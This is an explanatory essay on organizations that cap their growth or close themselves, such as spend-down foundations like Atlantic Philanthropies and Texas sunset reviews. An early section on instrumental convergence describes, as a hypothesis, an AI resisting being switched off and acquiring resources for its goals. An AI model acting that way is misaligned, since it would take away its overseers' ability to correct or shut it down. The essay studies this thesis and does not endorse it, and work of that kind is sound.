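# Organizations that limit their growth or dissolve themselves

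## What counts as an organization limiting itself

An organization limits itself when it stops growing or closes because of a rule or decision made by the organization or its founders, even though it could have continued. Freedom to Marry, the American campaign for same-sex marriage, closed after the Supreme Court ruling it had worked for, although it still had support. A small charity that closes after its grants stop and its volunteers leave has not limited itself, because it had little choice.

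Self-limiting organizations come in several forms. Spend-down foundations plan to give away their whole endowment and close. Legislatures create some public bodies with a sunset clause, which ends the body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Founders set up some trusts and companies for a single task, and some campaigns disband once they have won. Other organizations stay open for decades under a growth cap, a rule that keeps their size, money or membership below a set level. These cases are interesting partly because several well-known theories would lead us to expect the opposite.

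### Why growth and survival are the usual expectation

Parkinson's law is popularly known as the claim that work expands to fill the time available. Parkinson (1955), the satirical essay in *The Economist* that introduced the law, is mostly about the growth of government offices. He argued that officials who feel overworked ask for two subordinates rather than one colleague, who would be a rival, and that the new staff then make work for each other. His main example was the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. Its officials increased from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the navy lost about a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships. His other example was the Colonial Office, which grew as colonies left the empire. Two departments chosen for satire cannot establish a law, but the motive he described is easy to recognize.

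Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, turned a similar suspicion into a model. Officials may care about salary, reputation, power or an office that is easy to run, and Niskanen held that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so officials try to maximize it. A bureau also trades a whole package of services for a whole budget, instead of selling by the unit, which lets it expand until the package costs as much as it is worth. In his worked example, the bureau produces two-thirds more than a competitive industry would, and its last unit costs about 158 to make and is worth about 33. In *Bureaucrats and politicians* (1975), Niskanen corrected himself and replaced the total budget with the discretionary budget, which is roughly what remains after the bureau has covered the minimum cost of its work. This is a weaker prediction about size, since an official who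 wants more money left over does not necessarily want a bigger bureau.

Neither argument requires officials to care what their department is for. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, staff and time, so even a campaigner who cares only about clean rivers has a reason to want a larger campaign next year.

Organizations often end, which is consistent with these theories. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared studies of public bodies and found that on average 54% of them ended during the period studied, or about 1.5% a year. The theories do make it surprising when the people in charge choose to end an organization, or accept an ending they could have escaped.

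### Instrumental convergence

Writers on artificial intelligence have extended the thought about resources to agents in general, in a thesis called instrumental convergence. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) will want many of the same means, such as resources and continued existence.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave an early statement of this idea. It listed several "drives", tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a short lecture on the paper, applies the idea to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the standard of its own goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.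 It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise their chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can often help the goal along later if it still exists, which gives it a reason to preserve itself. An organization that has already achieved its aim, or whose aim goes better without it, does not obviously have this reason.

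*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain means would help many agents reach their goals. The second is that many agents will actually pursue those means, which does not follow automatically from the first. Two researchers whom the journalist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) disagree about whether it does. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize that it must survive to do what people asked of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, replied that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world.

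### Why organizations can serve as test cases

The instrumental thesis derives an agent's interest in survival from its goal, so it does not require a survival instinct. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* offers the reassurance that AI never had to evolve and so never developed such an instinct, but this does not refute the thesis. Humans are poor evidence either way, because evolution gave them a wish to survive that does not depend on their plans, which makes it hard to tell what their goals alone would make them do. Organizations are the obvious candidates for a better test, because they have goals, no evolved drives of their own, and a long record.

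List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organizations can literally be agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Firms, courts, churches and states can meet these conditions, and social scientists cannot explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents. A profit-maximizing firm may even fit the economist's picture of a rational agent better than any human being does. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not qualify, because ascribing a common purpose to them does not help explain their behavior.

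Organizations are an imperfect comparison for artificial agents, mainly because the people inside them have evolved drives. Parkinson's and Niskanen's arguments depend entirely on those people and their promotions, salaries and standing. Staff wishes may therefore be enough to explain why an organization grows, without instrumental convergence. Closure is more informative, because the staff have usually had to give up jobs they could have kept. But they may have done so for reasons an artificial agent would lack, such as loyalty to a founder or tiredness.

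AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* applies the argument that advanced AI would probably ruin humanity's future to corporations instead. Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large, and they seek power, yet few people consider them a threat to human survival. The essay also gives the replies that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. These replies apply equally to reassuring examples of organizations that limit themselves. If a charity closes because it consists of decent people, its closure is weak evidence about how an AI system not made up of such people would behave.

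### A three-part test

An ending counts as self-limitation only if it meets three conditions:

- The organization could have continued. It had the money, support and legal authority to go on, or could have obtained them.
- The limit came from the organization's own rules, its founders or its leaders.
- The organization's resources did not simply move to a copy of itself.

Similar conditions apply to a growth cap. The organization must have been able to grow, it or its founders must have set the cap, and the surplus must not have gone into a parallel organization under the same management.

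Bankruptcy fails the first condition, because a bankrupt organization has lost the means to go on. When a hostile government abolishes an agency, the agency could have continued, but its opponents imposed the limit. A merger usually fails the condition on resources, because the money, staff and purpose carry on inside a larger organization. Renaming an organization doesn't count either, because only the name ends.

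Scholars of public administration disagree about what counts as the end of an organization. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (2017), describe one group of researchers who treat nearly every structural change as a termination, since each is an act of political control. On that view, the Dutch air traffic control agency ended in some sense in 1998, when the government renamed it. A second group counts only bodies that cease to exist in any form. The choice affects reported death rates, and Kuipers and colleagues suspect that one count, in which 109 of 153 organizations ended within 23 years, leans toward finding discontinuity. The strict view is the right one here because the question is whether an agent gave up resources or continued existence, and a renamed agency has given up neither.

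Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, shows why the condition about copies is needed. Searing studied eight small mental-health nonprofits in New York State, four of which appeared dead in official filings. Through interviews, Searing found that only one of the four was gone. Another was still operating, and a third was what Searing calls a zombie, an organization that has never formally disbanded but no longer pursues its mission. The fourth had "reincarnated", meaning that most of its people had disbanded one entity and formed another with a similar purpose.

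Searing also found that nonprofits targeting a particular law or regulation were likely to close once the matter was settled, but that they tended to come back with a related target or widen their scope if other circumstances were favorable. Eight organizations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that we can conclude very little from an announcement of "mission accomplished" until someone has checked where the people and the money went.

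### Where the limit sits and how it takes effect

Organizations that pass the test differ in what keeps the limit in place. A limit in the goal is part of what the organization is trying to achieve, so continuing past it would not serve that goal. For example, the founder of Atlantic Philanthropies wanted his fortune put to use during his lifetime, and a permanent endowment would have defeated that purpose. Someone else enforces an outside limit, whether or not the organization agrees with it. The Washington Naval Agreement of 1922 capped the number of ships in the British navy regardless of what the Admiralty wanted.

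The naval case also shows a weakness of outside limits. The treaty covered ships but not officials, and by Parkinson's figures the number of officials grew anyway. An outside limit restrains only what the people who set it thought to measure, whereas an organization that does not want to grow has no reason to look for gaps in it. But a limit built into an organization's goal lasts only as long as the goal does, and the goal can change as boards and staff change.

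The two can overlap. A founder may write a closing date into a trust deed because their aim is short-lived. Trustees who share that aim will close the trust willingly. For later trustees who would rather continue, the date works as an outside limit, but only if a court or somebody else will enforce it. The date meets the second condition of the test in both cases because the founder set it.

Three further terms describe how a limit takes effect. The end condition is the date, event or amount at which the organization should close, such as 31 December 2030, the repeal of a certain law, or the last dollar of an endowment. Ending by default means that the organization closes unless someone acts to continue it. Renewal power is the authority to extend the organization's life past its end condition.

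A law might create a commission that expires after five years unless the legislature votes to extend it. The fifth anniversary is the end condition, the commission ends by default, and the legislature has the renewal power. If the law instead required the commission's members to close it when its work was complete, there would still be an end condition, but the members would have to decide that it had been met and then act, even though they would lose their positions. The commission would continue for as long as they delayed.

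### Two borderline cases

Some endings are hard to classify. Suppose a charity for deaf children announces its closure. In the same month, it transfers its reserves, staff and donor list to a larger charity for deaf children, and its director joins that charity's board. The closing charity was solvent and its own leaders made the decision, so it meets the first two conditions of the test. It fails the third because the same people are pursuing the same goal with the same money, which makes the closure a merger.

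A transfer of money does not by itself settle whether a closure counts as self-limitation, because American law requires a dissolving charity to pass any remaining assets to other charitable purposes or to government. The closure would count if the charity had divided its reserves among a dozen unrelated groups and its staff had left to find other work.

In the other example, a national association orders one of its local branches to close, although the branch has money in the bank and plenty of members. This is a limit on the branch from outside, so it fails the second condition. It is also hard to say that the association limited itself, because it still exists and has probably taken back the branch's funds. List's criterion helps to settle whether the branch or the association is the agent. If the association's plans are enough to explain what the branch did, there is no need to ascribe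 goals to the branch, and the closure is an internal reorganization.

The answer changes if the association founded the branch for a fixed term, say to run a three-year vaccination drive, and closed it on schedule. The limit then came from the branch's founder, so the second condition holds. The branch could still fail the whole test if the association then moved the same staff and budget straight into a new branch with the same job.

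## Foundations that spend all their money and close

A private foundation is a charity that makes grants from an endowment, a fund of invested money. It has no customers and usually doesn't need to raise money, so a prudent foundation can last for centuries, and most intend to. Spend-down foundations, which deliberately spend their whole endowment and close, are some of the clearest cases of self-limitation because a lack of money didn't force them to end.

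### How long an endowment lasts

A foundation's lifespan depends on the size of its endowment, E, the yearly return it earns after inflation, r, and the amount it pays out each year, P. In the first year the investments earn rE. If P is no larger than that, the foundation can pay it forever. If P is larger, the foundation has to sell some investments to cover the gap. It then earns less the next year and has to sell more. With a constant return and a constant payout at the end of each year, the money lasts n years:

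n = −ln(1 − rE/P) / ln(1 + r)

The formula comes from setting E equal to the present value of n equal payments, which is P × [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r, and solving for n.

A foundation with a $4 billion endowment that earns 5.6% a year would earn $224 million in the first year. If it paid out $400 million a year, it would have to take $176 million from its capital that year and $186 million the next, and it would run out of money after about 15 years. The endowment and rate of return in this example are close to the figures behind the plans of the Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation whose closure *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) began to chronicle.

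| Yearly payout | How long $4 billion lasts at 5.6% | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| $224 million | forever | no limit |
| $240 million | 50 years | $11.9 billion |
| $300 million | 25 years | $7.6 billion |
| $400 million | 15 years | $6.0 billion |
| $600 million | 9 years | $5.1 billion |

A distant end date requires very little extra spending. To close in 50 years, this foundation would need to pay out only about 7% more each year than one that planned to last forever.

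A foundation that pays out a fixed percentage of its remaining assets never reaches zero, so a founder who wants it to close has to choose the spending rule carefully. *Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower, 2009) describes a founder who ordered a foundation to close but also wrote spending instructions that kept the endowment from shrinking. To obey both, the trustees would have had to give everything away in a single day, so they planned to seek permission to change the rule.

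A foundation that pays $224 million a year forever overtakes the $6.0 billion total in its 27th year and still has its $4 billion. But if we discount later payments at the same 5.6%, both plans are worth exactly $4 billion today. Which plan does more good therefore depends on whether grants made now produce benefits that grow faster than the investments would have. One of Atlantic's staff told Proscio that this faster growth was the case for spending down, adding "in theory". A trustee conceded that nobody had ever shown with evidence that one big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later.

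### Why founders choose an ending

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, gave the classic argument for spending down in a 1929 essay, *Principles of Public Giving*. He pointed out that needs change and that a fund tied to one purpose can outlast that purpose. His examples included a St. Louis fund for travelers going to settle the American West, which still had money long after the need had faded. He also thought that trustees who must preserve capital become timid, and that permanent institutions become bureaucratic. He expected later generations to provide for their own needs.

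The Rosenwald Fund, Julius Rosenwald's foundation, is best known for helping to build schools for Black children in the rural South. Its rules required the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The rules also set six-year terms, which made it harder for any group of trustees to become attached to the institution. Rosenwald died in 1932, so the trustees could have kept the fund open until 1957, but they closed it in 1948.

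Rosenwald worried that foundations would follow a dead donor's instructions for too long. Many of the donors and trustees whom Ostrower interviewed worried instead that foundations would abandon those instructions. The reason they gave most often for closing was to stay true to the donor's wishes. Some thought that Henry Ford "must be turning over in his grave" at what the Ford Foundation had become.

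Ostrower's survey is consistent with this worry. Among foundations whose donors had died, 91% of those planning to close said that following the donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65% of those planning to last forever. There was no significant gap among foundations whose donors were still alive. But the foundations were describing themselves, and donors who care a lot about having their wishes followed may also be more likely to set an end date, so the survey can't show that an end date keeps trustees faithful.

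Other reasons were more personal. Some donors enjoyed giving and wanted to see the results. Others had no children, or had children who weren't interested in their causes. One board head said the founders had set up their foundation mainly to keep the money from a wayward son. Ostrower was struck by how rarely anyone linked the closure to a particular charitable goal. In many of these foundations, the end date therefore guards against future trustees, who may experience it as a limit imposed from outside. Only the minority who think the money does more good if spent sooner treat the end date as part of their goal.

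### The case for lasting forever

The main argument for keeping a foundation open indefinitely is that some problems outlast any reasonable deadline. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025), Elizabeth Dale, a scholar of family philanthropy, said that social change has setbacks as well as progress, and needs funders that can stay through both. The article also described the Ford Family Foundation in rural Oregon, which has spent 20 years working with parents who lost their children to the welfare system and later got them back. Some of those parents now advise county officials. The foundation's president said that such work doesn't happen in a five-year initiative, and that few other funders in the area would stay so long.

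Supporters of closing reply that new donors will come along. LaMarche (2009), then Atlantic's chief executive, pointed out that several of the most prominent foundations of the day, including Gates, had not existed a few decades earlier. This is a reasonable answer for philanthropy as a whole, but it doesn't help a small charity whose region has only one large funder. Some of the trustees Ostrower interviewed served on foundations that were the only large funder in their region, and they did not know where their grantees would go for money.

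A deadline can also affect the quality of grants. One of Ostrower's interviewees acknowledged that the pressure to spend had led to some poor decisions, and others said it pushed them toward large institutions that could absorb large sums. A couple thought an end date encouraged new ideas, but another thought it made people cautious because they would get no second chance.

One interviewee preferred to close his own foundation but did not think anyone could show that closing is better in general. He added that banning perpetual foundations would lose the money of donors who give because they want something permanent. That seems right, and the evidence supports letting donors choose, though it is too limited to show which choice is better.

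### How Atlantic came to close

The Atlantic Philanthropies was the largest foundation that had ever deliberately spent all its money and closed. Charles Feeney, a co-founder of the retail chain Duty Free Shoppers, created Atlantic in 1982 and gave it almost his entire fortune two years later. After the sale of his shares in 1996, the endowment was worth $3.5 billion.

Feeney disliked explaining himself and preferred to hand people things to read. He gave nearly everyone involved an 1889 essay by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie urging the rich to give their money away during their lifetimes. Carnegie's own charities, Proscio notes, still operate as permanent institutions. For 17 years, Atlantic had no planned end date. In October 1999, Feeney read the board a statement of about 200 words. Grants would come to nearly $400 million that year, a rate that would eventually use up the endowment.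 He proposed raising them to $450 million and asked the trustees to consider a lifespan of 20 to 30 years.

The trustees agreed in principle but passed no resolution. One of them told Proscio that at the rate they were making grants "the spend-down was going to happen anyway". Feeney was also too optimistic about the numbers. In the illustration above, spending $450 million a year would use up the money in less than 13 years, and making it last 20 would take a return of more than 9% after inflation.

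John Healy became chief executive in September 2001 and noticed that the foundation was on course to spend all its money and close, although nobody had decided that it should. He told the board what the figures showed and asked whether the trustees wanted this. He thought leaving the question open would cause trouble, because the staff could work out what the spending meant for their own jobs and the grantees were entitled to an honest answer.

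The trustees met for a planning retreat at the end of January 2002. Using projections from the chief investment officer, they settled on a life of 15 to 18 years, with spending of about $400 million a year until 2016 or slightly later. Feeney had hoped for a longer life and higher yearly spending. The trustees also began to narrow the foundation's work, and within the year had chosen four fields: aging, disadvantaged children, health and human rights. According to Healy, even this happened "with no formal resolution". In March 2003 the board adopted a written statement that Atlantic would spend its whole endowment, probably within 12 to 15 years.

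The limit therefore began as a shared understanding rather than a written rule like Rosenwald's. Feeney and his first chief executive, Harvey Dale, had tended to pick trustees who saw the world as Feeney did, and one trustee recalled that "such reverence" for Feeney made opposition unthinkable. Closing by a set date was part of what these trustees were trying to achieve. A board of people without ties to Feeney might have treated the 2003 statement as a policy it was free to revise.

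### Keeping the money on schedule

Once Atlantic had an approximate end date, it needed a different investment policy. A perpetual foundation can put 60% or more of its money into risky, slow-to-sell assets, because it pays out only about 5% a year and can wait for markets to recover. Atlantic had invested similarly, and the falling market of 2000 to 2003 hurt it badly just as the trustees were setting their timetable. It had only about 15 years to recover.

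The safest choice would have been inflation-linked bonds that matured as the grants fell due. Proscio puts their yield at around 2% after inflation, against the nearly 6% that Atlantic expected from its own portfolio. By the formula, $4 billion at 2% supports $400 million a year for about 11 years, roughly four years less than at the return Atlantic expected. In October 2003 the board chose a middle course, cutting back on shares and relying mainly on hedge funds that aimed for steady returns in any market. In late 2006 its investment committee went further and approved the sale of nearly $750 million in shares, bonds and commodities, which some observers thought premature. Atlantic lost 16% from peak to trough in the financial crisis that followed, while many similar institutions lost twice as much.

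Atlantic found it harder to control its own spending. Feeney liked to seize large opportunities, and by 2005 several exceptional grants had pushed commitments well above the target. In September, Healy and Philip Coates, the new chief investment officer, showed the trustees what would happen under good, poor and bad markets. If Atlantic kept to its budget from then on, it could continue making grants until the end of 2016 in good or poor markets, but would have to stop a year earlier in bad ones. If it overspent by another $20 million a year for four years, it would have to stop one year early in poor markets and two years early in bad ones. They told the trustees that not much room remained for unplanned grants.

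Some trustees feared instead that Atlantic would not find enough good uses for $350 million a year and would stay open past its end date with money left to spend. Feeney thought spending too slowly was worse than spending too boldly. But the board decided that overspending was the greater risk and approved the restraint that Healy and Coates had recommended.

Atlantic then exceeded its targets in each of the next three years. Returns of more than 14% in both 2006 and 2007 covered the excess until the crash of 2008. By June 2009 Atlantic had promised about $850 million that it had not yet paid. The budget had counted only new promises, so managers could do little about the cash due to go out. That year they set limits on yearly payments for the first time, starting just under $550 million and falling to $400 million by 2012. They changed the size of the grants but still planned to end grantmaking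 in about 2016.

Dale, by then a trustee, suggested in 2007 that Atlantic did not need to turn everything into cash. It could hold riskier assets for higher returns and give whatever remained at the end to other institutions. Under his proposal, staff and programs could also move to organizations that would keep pursuing Atlantic's goals. One trustee called the idea "shadow perpetuity". Others doubted that most grantees could manage such assets. By 2010 the investment committee had discussed the proposal several times without making a formal decision, and Atlantic continued to manage the portfolio for closure.

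Dale's proposal is a good test of where self-limitation stops, because moving the money, employees and programs together into a friendly institution would have come close to a merger. Giving a building or some shares to an unrelated charity, by contrast, is an ordinary grant in another form.

Atlantic eventually gave some of its assets directly to grantees instead of selling them first. Lurie reports in *Operating for Limited Life* that Atlantic owed Cornell University the last $120 million of a $350 million grant and paid by handing over its remaining private equity, which was worth almost $160 million. Cornell returned the difference over the following year. Atlantic also gave an apartment complex to the University of California, San Francisco, and its Bermuda office building to a local community foundation.

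### Asking employees to work themselves out of a job

When Healy announced in 2002 that the organization would close and its programs would change, he expected the staff to take the news badly, but found that "nobody was bothered" about the closure. The staff wanted to know what would happen to their programs. Most of the employees Proscio interviewed several years later were still unconcerned, since few had planned to stay another decade anyway. This is weak evidence that people readily accept the end of their organization, because an end 15 years away affects them very little. Employees outside the United States had more to lose, as their countries had few other foundations to work for.

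Uncertainty was a bigger problem. A team of managers began planning the closure in 2005 and stopped meeting in early 2007, when a new chief executive wanted to review the programs first. In 2009 some employees still believed that the team met every month, and a few worried that it was secretly deciding who would lose their jobs. Proscio (2014) found in *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* that later staff cuts had made people fear a "tap on the shoulder" at any moment.

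Atlantic responded in 2012 by publishing a severance formula that rewarded long service. People who left early still received part of their severance, and those who left within three months of their planned date received all of it. In 2013 managers gave every employee an individual end date, either fixed or open to extension. They had expected people to welcome extensions, but some said they would rather have a firm date so that they could plan. Departures took place only in June and December so that staff were not constantly saying goodbye to colleagues. Atlantic also offered fellowships of up to a year at other organizations, paying most or all of the salary. Departing staff could apply for these, and the receptionist received the first one.

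Atlantic had 124 employees in 2010 and the equivalent of 21.5 in March 2018. Feeney and the trustees had decided to close the foundation, but the employees bore much of the personal burden. Atlantic was rich enough to compensate them well, while a poorer organization would have had to rely much more on their goodwill.

### The last grants

The original plan was to keep grants steady and then taper them off. Christopher Oechsli, who became chief executive in 2011, persuaded the board to finish with a burst of large grants instead, some to new recipients. The end date didn't change, but existing programs had to finish earlier to make room.

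In this final phase, Atlantic gave the most money, $660 million, to the Atlantic Fellows, a program that trains and connects people working for fairer and healthier societies. The program carries Atlantic's name and has continued after the foundation closed, so it is Atlantic's closest thing to a successor. But it received only about a twelfth of the more than $8 billion that Atlantic gave away in its lifetime, and it did not take over Atlantic's role as a general grantmaker. Atlantic passes the three-part test fairly comfortably.

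By the end of 2016, Atlantic had moved its endowment into cash and other secure holdings and made its final grant commitments. It then spent more than three years paying out those grants. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2021) date its closure to September 2020, when Feeney was still alive at 89.

### How common closing is, and how little it changes

Ostrower used a 2003 survey of 850 American foundations that had at least one employee. Seventy of them, or 8%, planned to close, 650 planned to last forever, and most of the rest were undecided. Ostrower saw no sign of a trend, since a survey from the early 1980s had found 10%. There may be one now. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in a 2025 survey of 524 family foundations by the National Center for Family Philanthropy, 13% had a limited life, up four percentage points in ten years, and more than a quarter were considering one.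 That increase within the Center's surveys is better evidence of a trend than the difference between Ostrower's 8% and the Center's 13%, because the two surveys covered different kinds of foundation.

Foundations of many sizes have announced that they will close. *Gearing Up to Spend Down* (2011) describes the decision of the AVI CHAI Foundation, which supported Jewish education, to spend its full endowment by early 2020. The Leon Levine Foundation, which has $2 billion, announced in 2025 that it would close in 50 years, to match the time its founder had spent running the Family Dollar stores. Its chair called 50 years "the outside limit". The Stupski Foundation in California, which is due to close in 2029, is spending much faster and decided to spend 76% of its remaining assets in 2025 alone.

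On 16 September 2026 the Wallace Global Fund (2026) announced that it would spend its entire endowment and challenged other foundations to pay out more. A grandson and a great-grandson of Henry A. Wallace, the American vice president, had become its co-chairs in 2012. The fund was already spending far faster than a foundation that needs to preserve its capital, and by its own account paid out 20% of its endowment in 2020. A foundation that paid out that same amount of money every year while earning 5.6% would last about six years.

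Planning to close seems to have little effect on a foundation's ordinary work. Ostrower found that foundations that planned to close and perpetual ones had about the same number of staff, pursued similar grantmaking goals and were equally likely to make long-term grants. Of those that planned to close, 46% often paid for grantees' general running costs, compared with 36% of perpetual foundations. They were also more likely to help grantees with fundraising and less likely to consider unsolicited applications. They rated their own asset management lower, partly because they had to move into safer investments near the end. More than a third of the people interviewed at closing foundations said the decision to close had no influence on them, and over half said they had done no planning for it.

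Atlantic's experience was similar. Proscio observed that its program staff wrote two rounds of detailed strategy papers that would have suited a perpetual foundation almost word for word. Its chief financial officer told Lurie that its finances also differed relatively little from a perpetual foundation's until about the last five years. An end date can apparently have little effect on a foundation's work for a long time, so what a foundation does in its middle years is weak evidence of whether it will close.

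### End dates that moved

A living founder can usually change a foundation's closing date. In 2006 the Gates Foundation said that it would spend all its money within 50 years of the deaths of its three trustees, Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett. It later shortened this to 20 years after the deaths of the Gateses. In May 2025 Bill Gates replaced the rule with a fixed date, 31 December 2045, when he would be 90. He said that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to the money. These changes all brought the closing date closer, but since it depends on his judgment, he could presumably also postpone it.

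George Soros originally did not want his Open Society Foundations to survive him, for the usual reason among founders who plan to close: he had seen other institutions stray far from their founders' intentions. In a 2011 essay, *My Philanthropy*, he explained that he had changed his mind. Capable people were devoting their lives to the foundations' work, and he had come to think it would be selfish to end that work when he died. The interests of staff can therefore keep an organization open even when the person in charge has no job to protect.

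Trustees who inherit an end date have less freedom. Ostrower found very few foundations whose trustees had considered ways around it. One trustee proposed closing the foundation as instructed and putting the assets into a new one controlled by the same family, arguing that the founder would have explicitly forbidden this if he had minded. This would have followed the wording of the rule but failed the third condition of the test. A trustee at another foundation had the same idea but soon dropped it because it went against the spirit of the founder's wishes. At a third foundation, trustees worried about their grantees looked for a legal way out but found none.

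One foundation in Ostrower's study postponed its closure. It had made no plans and, as the date approached, didn't have enough time to give the money away well, so it obtained the legal approval it needed for an extension. Trustees can therefore change a closing date they inherited, but they may have to convince somebody outside the foundation. Some trustees at other foundations chose to close earlier than planned because they were growing old and wanted to finish while the board still included people who had known the donor.

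Lankelly Chase, a British foundation, is also short of time. It announced in 2023 that it would give away all its assets, then more than £100 million, and close by March 2028. Civil Society's *Funder publishes plans for final £5m of grants ahead of closure* (2026) reports that the foundation still had £94 million at the end of March 2026, after distributing £17.7 million in the previous year. To finish on time, it would have to give away an average of about £47 million a year, even if its investments earned nothing. A spokesperson said the closing date had not changed.

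## Government bodies with an expiry date

A legislature can usually extend the sunset date it sets for a public body by passing an ordinary law, as often as it likes, so whether the date limits anything depends on what legislators do when it arrives. A foundation's trustees, by contrast, may need outside approval to move a closing date they inherited.

### Reversing the default

Without a sunset clause, a public body stays open until a new law closes it. In an American state, its opponents normally have to get a bill past both houses of the legislature and the governor, while its supporters need only one of the three to block it. A sunset clause closes the body on a set date unless a new law renews it, so the supporters have to get a bill past all three and the opponents need only one to block it.

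A sunset clause could make an agency much more likely to close even if politicians' opinions of it stay the same. Suppose that each house and the governor independently has an 80% chance of supporting an agency. Under the ordinary rule, the agency closes only if all three oppose it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under a sunset clause, it closes unless all three support it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

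Real politicians don't decide independently of one another. They know what will happen if no bill passes, and they can bargain to prevent it. The example therefore exaggerates the likely effect of a sunset clause, especially for an agency that almost nobody is willing to lose.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Colorado created the first state sunset process in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977 after scandals had damaged public confidence in government. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, the legislative agency that runs the Texas process, 34 more states have since adopted some version of it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over the next 12 years. For an agency with a closing date in 2027, the process works like this:

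1. The Legislature has already written the date into the agency's statute.
2. By September 2025, the agency sends the commission a self-evaluation describing its purpose, its performance and any problems that the review should consider.
3. The commission's staff spend three to eight months reviewing the agency. They start with whether Texas still needs it, and then look at how well it works. They interview employees and policymakers, invite confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations.
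4. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds to the report and anyone can testify. Ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators. They usually meet again about a month later to vote on whether to recommend continuing the agency, abolishing it or merging it with another.
5. Legislative lawyers turn the recommendations into a bill, which goes through the normal process between January and June 2027. The Legislature can rewrite it. The new law can continue the agency for up to 12 years, which is the usual term.
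6. If the Legislature doesn't continue the agency, it has until 1 September 2028 to finish its business. It keeps its legal powers during this final year and then stops all activity.

The Texas Sunset Act also determines what happens to a closing agency's resources. Unless another law provides otherwise, unspent appropriations lapse and money in the agency's dedicated funds goes to the state's general fund. Its property goes to the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, unless the governor chooses another agency to receive it. The governor also names an agency to honor outstanding debts and contracts. These rules make it hard for a closing agency to pass its reserves to a successor it chooses.

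Some bodies go through the review without facing closure, including river authorities and agencies that the Texas constitution created. The commission itself has no sunset date either, so it continues unless the Legislature passes a bill to abolish it.

The Texas Lottery Commission reached its expiry date in 2025. The reviewers had found that its members often played a passive role and had no clear vision for its future. The Legislature declined to pass either of two bills to continue it, and it ceased to exist on 1 September. But a separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and gave the lottery program a new closing date in 2029. This was closer to a merger than to an organization giving up its work, so the case fails the third condition of the test for self-limitation.

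### What the Texas totals show

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programs since 1977. The Legislature has abolished 42 of these bodies outright (7% of the reviews) and another 54 while merging them or transferring their work, for a total of 96 (16%).

These percentages are shares of the 603 reviews, so they don't give the chance that a particular agency will eventually close. An agency reviewed four times is counted four times, and some reviews covered bodies that couldn't close.

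We also can't tell from the totals how many closures the clause caused, since legislators can abolish an agency without such a clause and might have closed some of the 42 anyway. The reviews may still improve the agencies that survive. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law, and credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985. This is a reason to keep holding reviews, but we learn little from it about whether expiry dates make agencies close.

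Texas has recently closed government bodies mostly through transfers and mergers. An older count by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed 37 closed outright and 41 closed with a transfer. Since then, Texas has closed five more outright and 13 more with a transfer.

The foundation also complains that the continuation bill has become a "must pass" bill, which interest groups use to enlarge government. Governor Ann Richards made a similar complaint when the state's insurance regulator came up for review in 1993. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that she called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". Her appointees said the review was also taking up much of their staff's time.

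A bill to renew an expiring agency is "must pass" only if legislators find closing the agency unacceptable. They probably do for an insurance regulator, because the state would still need somebody to supervise insurers. The sunset clause then forces legislators to decide how to continue the agency, but is unlikely to end it.

### How often public bodies end anyway

Whether 16% is high depends on how often public bodies end without a process like the one in Texas. The classic study is *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist. He compared the organizations inside the main federal executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 on the earlier list, 27 (15%) had gone by 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives the same figure.

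Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, describes Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or about 6%. But 246 of those agencies appeared after 1923, and Kaufman selected them because they still existed in 1973, so none of them could have been counted as a death. The 50-year death rate should be calculated from the 175 agencies that existed in 1923.

Lewis's own results were very different. He followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and reported that 62% had ended by the end of that period. But his count of 251 endings comes to 59%, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

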